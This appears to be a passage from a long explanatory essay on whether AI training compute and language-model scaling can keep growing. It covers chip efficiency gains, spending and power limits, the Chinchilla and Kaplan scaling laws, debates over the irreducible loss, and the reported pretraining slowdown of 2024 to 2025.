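But without better manufacturing processes, the other gains probably would have been smaller too. Better processes supplied the transistors for the circuits that multiply blocks of numbers. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors on about 560 square millimetres of silicon, and the H100 has 80 billion on 814, so density rose nearly eightfold. Dally credits the process with only a 2.5x gain over the same period, but some of the extra transistors presumably made the gains in the other rows possible. Better processes also cut the energy of each operation, which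 kept the denser chips from running too hot.

Another estimate attributes more of the growth to smaller transistors. In the discussion of *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov's essay on the future of training compute, one commenter estimated that the speed of a given area of chip rises about 1.35x a year when the number format stays the same. The commenter attributed 1.25x of this to transistor density and 1.1x to Nvidia's designs. An eightfold rise in density over ten years is 1.23x a year, so the commenter's density figure looks about right. If the whole density gain is counted as the contribution of smaller transistors, their share of the growth in training compute rises to 17%, and without that gain the product of the three factors would have been 2.9x a year.

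The true figure probably lies between the two. Dally's is likely too low, because Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC to make them, so it has a reason to stress design. Dally also gives round numbers without a method. The higher figure assumes that designers would have found no other use for a fixed number of transistors. Even by that figure, more than 80% of the growth came from sources other than smaller transistors.

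The past split may not last, because the two largest items in Dally's table, shorter numbers and lower instruction overhead, have little room left to improve. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number has a single bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Dally shows that if these are evenly spaced, rounding can introduce an error of up to 33%, while spacing them logarithmically reduces the worst case to 9%. That makes 4 bits more usable but doesn't make much shorter numbers practical. Training also needs more precision than running a finished model, and new formats have taken three to four years to come into wide use, according to Epoch AI. Instruction overhead is already down to about a quarter of the energy used for the useful work, so eliminating it would save only about a fifth of the total energy.

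Dally still expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from number formats, skipping zeros and moving data shorter distances. A research chip that Nvidia built on a 5 nm process provides some evidence for this. It performed 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times as many as the H100, which is made on a similar process. However, the research chip used 4-bit numbers where the H100 figure assumes 8-bit ones, half of its inputs were zeros, and it ran at a low voltage, which slows a chip down. A tenfold gain is also modest by recent standards, since Nvidia's efficiency rose 1,250-fold in twelve years, and at that pace a tenfold gain would take only about four years.

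### What remains when spending stops growing

If a developer's budget and the length of its training runs both stay fixed, its training compute can grow only as fast as computing power per dollar. Epoch AI calculated from the chips customers bought that this has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval 1.36x to 1.66x). The measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the number of bits shows no improvement.

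Three years is a short period, and the gains were uneven. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over. But a longer comparison supports the average. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful, which makes it 37 times as cost-effective, an improvement of about 1.5x a year. Some of Epoch AI's earlier estimates were around 1.3x a year.

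The time needed for a thousandfold increase is ln 1,000 divided by the logarithm of the annual growth.

| Growth a year | Situation | Years to 1,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | The trend since 2020 continues | 4.3 |
| 1.49x | Fixed spending and training time, with chips improving as they have since 2023 | 17 |
| 1.36x | As above, without process gains at Dally's rate | 22 |
| 1.19x | As above, without density gains at the commenter's rate | about 40 |
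| 1.10x | Process gains at Dally's rate and nothing else | 72 |

Today, growth in AI's compute would slow far more if spending stopped growing than if transistors stopped shrinking. But if spending and training time stayed fixed, smaller transistors would account for 23% of the remaining growth on Dally's figures and 56% on the commenter's, up from 7% and 17% now.

Newer processes cost more, which complicates the dollar figures. Asterisk cites industry estimates that the cost of each transistor stopped falling in 2011, at the 28 nm generation, and has since risen. Chips still became much better value, partly because the silicon that does the arithmetic is a small part of their cost. According to Epoch AI, logic dies make up only 13 to 14% of what AI chip designers spend on components, while memory makes up 63%. A faster die can therefore be worth buying even if its transistors cost more,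 as long as the memory keeps up with it.

Lower profit margins could also make compute cheaper. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Google pays close to the manufacturing cost, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. If competition closed that gap entirely, the one-time gain would equal a little over two years of progress at the current rate.

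### Nesov's case for a slowdown after 2028

Nesov's essay explores what would happen if funding reached a limit. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power, an increase of 3.55x a year. The largest training systems cost $4 to 5 billion in 2024 and would cost $22 to 28 billion in 2026. If that trend continued, they would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

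Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stopped growing at $140 billion, computing would grow only as fast as price-performance improves, which Nesov puts at 1.4x a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take 22 years, until about 2050.

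The commenter who stressed transistor density thought this too pessimistic, arguing that chip production could grow 1.3x a year and chip efficiency 1.2x, for a total of about 1.56x. Nesov reached almost the same rate by assuming spending could grow 10% a year, and moved the date to 2045. Nesov gave less weight to the argument that Nvidia's margins would shrink, calculating that this would save less than three years.

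By contrast, another commenter argued that price-performance might stall if spending on chips stopped growing, because chip sales pay for the industry's growing research effort. Nesov replied that semiconductor research takes many years to pay off, so the results of this decade's spending could sustain progress through the 2030s. Nesov's guess is reasonable, but neither side has much evidence, since the industry has never had a boom like this one.

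Funding has continued so far. Epoch AI's June 2026 timeline showed the Abilene site reaching the equivalent of about a million H100s in November, close to what Nesov expected. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's is growing 3x.

Part of this growth can't continue, because the leading developers have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and pass 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast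 as the total.

Expanding the total is already expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter has slowed from about 6x in 2023 to 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the total, keeping up fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

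Epoch AI therefore expects much the same turning point as Nesov but doesn't expect progress to stop. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would add new chips to the ones they already own, and they could keep improving their models with the compute they have.

### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Longer training supplied a third of past growth and will probably stop doing so first. A developer that starts a run earlier gets more computing time before the planned release but has to commit to older methods and chips. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T is worth

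T × e^(−gT),

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress triples what developers can do with a given amount of compute each year and that price-performance rises 1.35x. That makes g = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months. Training runs have been getting 1.4x longer each year since 2020 and would reach that length around 2027, though the 90% interval runs from 2025 to 2029.

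Developers may have stopped lengthening training runs well short of the practical limit. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training runs had settled at around two months, and projects that future growth in training compute will come from using more chips. If training time stays constant and chips get 1.41 times faster each year, fivefold annual growth in compute requires 3.5 times as many chips each year.

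### Power, parts and construction

More chips need more electricity. In 2024 Epoch AI worked out how much a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need in 2030, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 16,000 H100s, each of which draws up to 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment are included, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient, that a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would save another factor of two, and that training would last three times as long:

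27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts.

This is about half a percent of American generating capacity, but few industrial sites use more than one gigawatt.

The fourfold gain in efficiency also depends partly on transistors, because it assumes that chips keep improving 1.28x a year. Without the part of that improvement that Dally attributes to manufacturing, the same run would need about 10 gigawatts. If training runs stay at their present length instead of tripling, it would need 17 gigawatts.

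Memory and packaging, not transistors, have limited the supply of AI chips. An AI chip needs a logic die, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging that joins them with very short connections. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. They could have outbid phone and computer makers for more logic dies, but had to wait for suppliers to expand production of memory and packaging.

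Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck until early 2025, when TSMC's expansion began to ease it. Memory then became scarce, and Epoch AI expects it to stay scarce through 2027. The supply of advanced logic is likely to tighten next, because Nvidia's Rubin generation uses TSMC's 3 nm process and AI will take up more of that capacity. All three are practical bottlenecks that suppliers can relieve by building more factories.

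Larger projects take longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
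| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of waiting. Investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits delay later generations too. By this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

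The slowdown hadn't appeared by late 2026. The estimate assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing 2.2x a year, and OpenAI's spending has since grown faster than that. Companies can also build quickly, as xAI did when it completed the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But a gigawatt-scale site typically takes about two years, and nobody has yet had to build chip factories on the scale shown in the last row.

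### The projections for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study combined these constraints to find the largest training run that would be possible by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in communication | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

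The last row reflects that training proceeds in steps, each of which has to finish before the next begins. Adding chips lets a developer process more text in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra text helps less and less. The time signals take to travel through the system also limits how many steps fit into a run.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible, and that power would limit their size before anything else did. Its 2025 update projected runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 gigawatts if current trends continue.

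The projection still looks attainable. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures list xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest known data centre, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If the site ran at 40% of its peak speed for three and a half months, as Nesov assumes for other systems, it could complete a run of about 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of 27 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Computing power would then have to grow about sevenfold over the following three years, or a little under 2x a year. The computing power of the largest single site has recently doubled every seven months, and a developer could also spread the run over several sites. It is harder to predict whether anyone will pay for the run and whether there will be enough useful data.

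### Asterisk's case that the end of Moore's law matters

By contrast, Asterisk's 2023 essay attributed the doubling of graphics processor speed about every two years mainly to smaller transistors and larger numbers of cores. It predicted that transistors would stop shrinking within a decade and included a pessimistic scenario in which chip speed stops rising by 2030.

Doubling every two years gives a factor of 32 in ten years. Dally attributes only 2.5x to the manufacturing process, and even the eightfold rise in density doesn't account for the full increase. The essay did point out that stacked transistors and specialised chips could keep speeds rising, and the industry has since invested in both.

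Asterisk's more alarming argument was that memory could limit the growth of training compute. Over twenty years, processor speed had risen 90,000-fold, while the rate at which memory could supply processors with data had risen only 30-fold. Asterisk calculated that unless developers let the time spent on memory transfers grow out of control, training compute could rise by no more than 3x by 2030 and 17x by 2040. Under that limit, it wrote, GPT-5 would arrive in 2040.

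Developers passed the training-compute limit calculated for 2030 within about a year. By Nesov's estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest models trained in 2024 took about 3 × 10²⁶, fifteen times as much. The calculation was wrong partly because each additional chip brings its own memory, so a larger cluster can also move more data at once. Memory bandwidth also grew faster than its old trend of 30-fold in twenty years, or 19% a year. Nvidia raised it from 3.4 terabytes per second on the H100 to 8 on the B200 in about two years. It did so by stacking memory chips and placing them beside the processor, an expensive method that accounts for much of memory's 63% share of component costs.

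Asterisk's warning that developers would have to spend much more if chips stopped improving was better supported. If the computing used in each training run grew fivefold a year for three more years and training time stayed fixed, a developer would have to spend about 38 times as much on each run at today's rate of chip improvement, or 125 times as much if chips didn't improve at all.

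## What do the scaling laws say about where improvement ends?

The most widely used scaling law predicts that language models will keep improving as developers add compute, though by less and less each time. The law includes no sudden stop, only a floor on prediction error called the irreducible loss. Researchers don't know exactly where that floor lies, and even a precise figure wouldn't show how capable a model could become, because a small gain in predicting text can bring a large gain in ability.

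### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, each on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the models' final losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the researchers built to test their results.

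E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues equate with the entropy, or built-in unpredictability, of natural text. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited size, since a model with N parameters can't represent every pattern in language, however well it is trained. B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training, since the model is trained on only D tokens, with a limited number of parameter updates.

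These two terms make up the reducible loss. A and B set their size, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore multiplies the model-size term by 10^(−0.34), or about 0.46. Compute is roughly 6ND, though it doesn't appear in the formula.

The formula also leaves out other influences on the loss. Beren lists numerical precision and the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Improving these can change the formula's constants.

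Increasing only the parameters or only the data stops helping fairly soon. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Even an infinitely large model trained on those tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.25 = 1.94. Chinchilla had about the same predicted loss with 70 billion parameters, because it was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

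### Why the first scaling law gave different advice

Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law set no floor below which the loss couldn't fall. Its exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. These are much smaller than the Chinchilla exponents, partly because they describe the whole loss, including the part that scaling can't reduce.

The two groups disagreed about how to use extra compute. With ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making both about 3.2 times larger. Most developers had followed Kaplan's earlier advice and trained increasingly large models on about 300 billion tokens.

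Hoffmann and colleagues give two reasons for the disagreement. First, the optimizer makes smaller and smaller adjustments during training, following a schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models, so a loss measured partway through was higher than it would have been if the schedule had ended there. This made short training runs look worse than they were and tilted the results toward larger models. Second, many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and trends among very small models don't carry over exactly to large ones. Kaplan's group also didn't count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model but little of a large one.

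The Chinchilla results suggest training on about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model. Developers often train a smaller model on far more text because smaller models are cheaper to run.

Kaplan's recipe for dividing compute between model size and data implied an end to scaling. It increased the data so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss possible with that much data. The two predictions crossed at about 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, where the loss would be about 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that models of this kind might reach their maximum performance there, though they thought the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Nesov estimates that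 GPT-4 used more than 20 times that much compute and the largest models of 2024 about 350 times. The contradiction disappears if developers instead increase the data at the faster rate given by the Chinchilla law.

### What more compute buys

For Chinchilla, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, a developer with a hundred times as much compute can increase both tenfold.

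| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 100x | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| 10,000x | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 1.75 |
| 1,000,000x | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 1.72 |

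Each hundredfold increase halves the reducible loss. The first lowers the total loss by 0.12, the second by 0.06 and the third by 0.03. Converted from loss to probability, the typical chance (the geometric mean) that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, 17.3% and 17.9%, and can never exceed 18.5%.

These are diminishing returns, but there is no wall, because a power law has the same shape at every scale. If a developer divides compute between parameters and data in the best way, the reducible loss falls in proportion to

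C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154),

where C is compute. A hundredfold increase then multiplies it by 0.49, almost the same as in the table.

The speed of these gains depends on spending. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. If spending stays fixed and price-performance rises 1.49x a year, the same increase takes eleven and a half years.

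The lower rows of the table are long extrapolations. In one set of experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of different sizes with fixed amounts of compute, up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Chinchilla used almost 200 times that much and did about as well as they had hoped. That is good evidence for extrapolating by a factor of 200, but much weaker evidence for a further factor of 10,000. The researchers also saw a slight curve where a pure power law would give a straight line, but left it out of the formula. A smooth formula fitted to smaller models couldn't show whether the trend would break at some larger scale.

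### Where the floor lies

The published value of E is probably too low. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points by reading positions and colours from a graph, then refitted the same formula.

| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
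| Chinchilla's predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with 100x compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Predicted loss with 10,000x compute | 1.75 | 1.85 |

The two estimates of E differ by about 0.12, which is as much as the original formula predicts the loss would fall with a hundredfold increase in compute. Under the refit, no amount of compute would bring the loss down to 1.81. The refit also puts Chinchilla's reducible loss at only 0.16, compared with 0.25 in the original.

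Besiroglu and colleagues make a strong case for their refit. One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early, which also explains why the original margins of error were so narrow. Margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The published constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, but the refit implies about 20, as do the other two methods in the original paper. The refit is also uncertain, because the losses were read from the graph's colours and are accurate only to within about 0.01. Its standard error for E is 0.03, a quarter of the gap between the two estimates of E.

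A better fit to the same data doesn't necessarily settle what happens at larger scales. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the compute needed to reach the same loss varied by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this spread came from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial dataset, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

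At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 14 takes about one and a half years and a factor of 146 takes about three. If spending stopped growing, they would take about seven years and twelve and a half years. The ambiguity therefore hardly affects a developer whose budget is growing quickly, but it greatly affects estimates of how far scaling can go on a fixed budget.

The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. It adds the effects of model size and data, while *Skaling* (2026) lets them interact, as Kaplan's formula did. In the farthest extrapolations on one collection of models, including the interaction cut the error by a factor of six in one test and by only about 6% in another.

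E is also not a constant of language. The loss per token depends on how the software divides text into tokens and on the type of text, since code is more predictable than conversation. The close match between Kaplan's estimate of 1.7 and Hoffmann's of 1.69 is probably a coincidence, because the two groups used different texts and different tokens.

### What a lower loss means for ability

A model with a loss close to E would have to be extremely capable, because E includes only what no predictor could work out. If a page contains a Sudoku puzzle followed by its solution, the solution adds nothing to E, because the puzzle determines every digit and an ideal predictor would get them all right. The same is true of a difficult calculation followed by its answer. The floor on loss therefore doesn't limit models to the ability of the people who wrote the text.

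The average loss also doesn't show which predictions improved. Suppose one token in a thousand is a crucial step in an argument, and a better model raises its probability from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only ln 9 / 1,000, or 0.002, which is less than 2% of the reduction from the first hundredfold increase in the table. Another model could reduce the loss much more by learning how websites format their menus, and few users would notice.

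A small gain in prediction may greatly raise a model's success rate on long tasks while barely changing it on short ones. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that makes a mistake on 2% of steps succeeds 13% of the time. Halving the error rate to 1% raises the success rate to 37%, and halving it again raises it to 61%. On a single-step task, the same two improvements would raise success only from 98% to 99.5%. However, real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, and nobody has shown that mistakes per step fall in line with the reducible loss.

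For example, the formula puts Chinchilla's loss about 3% below Gopher's. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied language tasks, the scores were 65.1% and 54.4%. Yet Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Chinchilla was also trained with a better optimizer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size and data.

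Attempts to predict a model's abilities from its loss have had little data. The blogger dynomight, in *First principles on AI scaling*, plotted BIG-bench scores against loss for three early models and estimated that halving Chinchilla's reducible loss would raise the score by about 17 points. Dynomight told readers not to trust the curve. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth decline in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do, just as smooth economic growth does not show which technologies produced it.

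### Why the loss might follow a power law

A theory that explained the power law could also show where it would end. Researchers have proposed several theories, but they imply different end points.

Some theories attribute the law to the structure of the data. A model might divide the space of possible texts into patches and make one prediction for each. If texts varied along only one dimension, doubling the number of patches would halve their width. If they varied along ten, halving the width would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many patches. The error then falls as a power of the number of patches, and the exponent gets smaller as the number of dimensions grows. Kaplan and colleagues mention a similar interpretation, in which the exponent is very roughly the inverse of the number of relevant features in the data. On this view, the law would end once the patches were finer than any real pattern,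 leaving only randomness.

*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) analyzes a simplified case in which the data contain a large but finite number of patterns whose strengths follow a power law. Larger models pick up weaker patterns, and the loss levels off once a model has learned them all. If this is right, the point where the loss levels off depends on the dataset, and a richer dataset would postpone it.

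*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) proposes that models learn separate skills or pieces of knowledge, starting with those that text requires most often. If the frequency of the k-th skill is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the loss that remains after a model has learned the first n skills is proportional to n^(−α). Each skill might appear suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly. This power law would break if the model ran out of skills to learn, or if the remaining skills were so rare that the training text contained too few examples of them. Rare skills can be important, such as writing new mathematical proofs, which make up very little text.

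Other theories attribute the law to the model. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* starts from the observation that models represent many more features than the count of numbers they use to represent each token, called the width. The features must therefore overlap, which is called superposition, and they interfere with each other. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Liu also argues that successive layers reduce error mainly by averaging, which makes part of the loss inversely proportional to the depth.

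In Kaplan's formula for model size, the number of parameters, N, is proportional to the depth times the square of the width. If depth and width increase in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width, so the loss in this theory, which is proportional to one over the width, falls as N^(−1/3). That exponent, about 0.33, is close to the 0.34 of the original Chinchilla fit and the 0.35 of the refit. The part of the loss due to interference should disappear once a model is wide enough to give every feature its own direction, but nobody knows how many features there are.

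The close match supports Liu's theory only weakly, because it involves one exponent, which other theories can also be adjusted to produce. Hoffmann and colleagues instead started from results for simpler networks and training methods, which led them to expect exponents of about 0.5. They urged researchers to find models and training methods that would raise the measured values. A tenfold cut in the reducible loss takes about three million times as much compute with the published exponents, but would take 10,000 times as much if both were 0.5.

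The power law could end under any of these theories, but none predicts at what size or when, because nobody has measured how many patterns, skills or features language contains. By contrast, engineers know roughly how short a silicon channel can be before electrons tunnel through it.

### Whether small exponents are a wall in themselves

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that the power law already makes further improvement impractical, so it hardly matters whether the law breaks down. They compare language models with Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. The error of a Monte Carlo estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times the work, which scientists already consider demanding. Kaplan's exponents are much smaller than the Monte Carlo exponent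 of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold cut takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources, and with the compute exponent of 0.05 it takes 10²⁰ times.

Coveney and Succi define a "wall", in the strict sense, as a point beyond which more resources make results worse. For example, a computer can estimate the slope of a curve more accurately by using smaller steps, but only until rounding errors start to make the estimate worse. They conclude that language models can't become reliable enough for science at any reasonable cost, but they don't claim that the models have reached a wall in this strict sense.

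The arithmetic is correct, and a 10²⁰-fold increase in compute is impossible. Chips at the efficiency limit estimated by Ho and colleagues, running on a year's worth of the world's energy, could provide only about 10¹¹ times Chinchilla's training compute.

But these figures come from a law with no minimum loss. The Chinchilla law has one, E, which is far above a tenth of Chinchilla's loss, so no amount of compute can cut the total loss tenfold. That doesn't make the models unreliable, because E reflects the unpredictability of text and doesn't measure mistakes. A better model can remove only the reducible loss, and cutting that tenfold takes about three million times the compute with the original constants, or 400,000 times with the refit. Coveney and Succi say that DeepMind's later results convey essentially the same message as Kaplan's. Both sets of results show diminishing returns, but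 under DeepMind's, a tenfold cut in the reducible loss takes less compute by a factor of more than 10¹³.

Three million times Chinchilla's compute is about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly ten times the largest run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. It would also need more than 10¹⁵ tokens, so data might run out first. Developers wouldn't have to get the whole increase in compute from more hardware, though. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) suggests reading the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work, and the resources needed to do that work can change. If price-performance rose 1.49x a year and algorithmic progress kept tripling the value of each operation each year, a developer with a fixed budget could cover a factor of three million in about ten years. Nobody knows whether algorithmic progress can continue at that rate for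 so long.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from loss to error. Coveney and Succi acknowledge that the two aren't equivalent, but they treat them as equivalent in their calculation. Chinchilla made 19% fewer mistakes than Gopher on MMLU with the same training compute. If mistakes fell with an exponent of 0.1, a 19% reduction would have required about eight times the resources.

Developers can also reduce errors without lowering the loss. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and a program can check the answers. With 22 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is about 10%, and with 44 it is about 1%, so doubling the computation cuts the failure rate tenfold. This works for proofs that a computer can verify and software that has to pass tests, but not where nobody can recognise a correct answer or where the model makes the same mistake every time.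 Coveney and Succi limit their calculation to plain language models, leaving out reasoning models and agents, which make the most use of repeated attempts and checking.

Coveney and Succi's explanation for the small exponents is also incomplete. They suggest that the process that lets a model learn complicated patterns also produces extreme errors, which take enormous amounts of data to correct. They add that large datasets contain many accidental correlations, which multiply as the dataset grows. Both effects may be real, but Coveney and Succi don't derive the size of the exponents from them. Models trained on more text predict unseen text better, so accidental correlations evidently don't overwhelm the useful ones at the scales tested so far.

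Coveney and Succi are right that a scaling curve with a gentle slope can stop progress as effectively as a hard limit if each step costs a hundred times as much as the last. The limit is then a practical one, and where it takes effect depends on how much developers are willing to pay and how useful each further reduction in loss turns out to be.

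## Has progress from scaling language models slowed?

OpenAI's base models got only slightly better at predicting text between early 2023 and late 2025, and many people concluded that scaling had stopped working. The finished models still became much more capable over those years, mostly through reinforcement learning. In 2026, text-prediction loss fell steeply again. Developers have disclosed little about how much of that fall came from extra compute and how much from better methods.

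### The reports of late 2024

In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, published that December, gives the details. OpenAI had been training a model called Orion to succeed GPT-4, but it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. An upcoming version of Google's Gemini fell short of the company's expectations. Anthropic had promised its largest model, Claude 3.5 Opus, by the end of the year, then removed that date from its website.

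Meanwhile, smaller models were doing better than expected. Google said its mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro performed about as well as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, its previous top model. Anthropic said its mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the larger Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced AI, just as evidence was growing that this approach might be reaching its limits.

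The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the reports, writing that Claude 3.5 Opus had performed as well as expected for its scale, but that Anthropic used it to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Understanding AI points out that a company would have little reason to sell a large model if it could transfer most of that model's ability to a smaller, cheaper one. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

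### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Each earlier numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and at that rate GPT-5 would have used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

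OpenAI might have held back because larger pretraining runs no longer paid off. But it also lacked the chips for a much larger run. It reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as good as an A100, so a run 100 times as large would take

25,000 × 100 / 3 ≈ 830,000 H100s

for the same length of time. You estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 graphics processors in total at the start of 2025, and by one estimate it spent 44% of its compute on answering users. Even on You's more modest estimate for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, OpenAI would have had to tie up about half its chips for three months.

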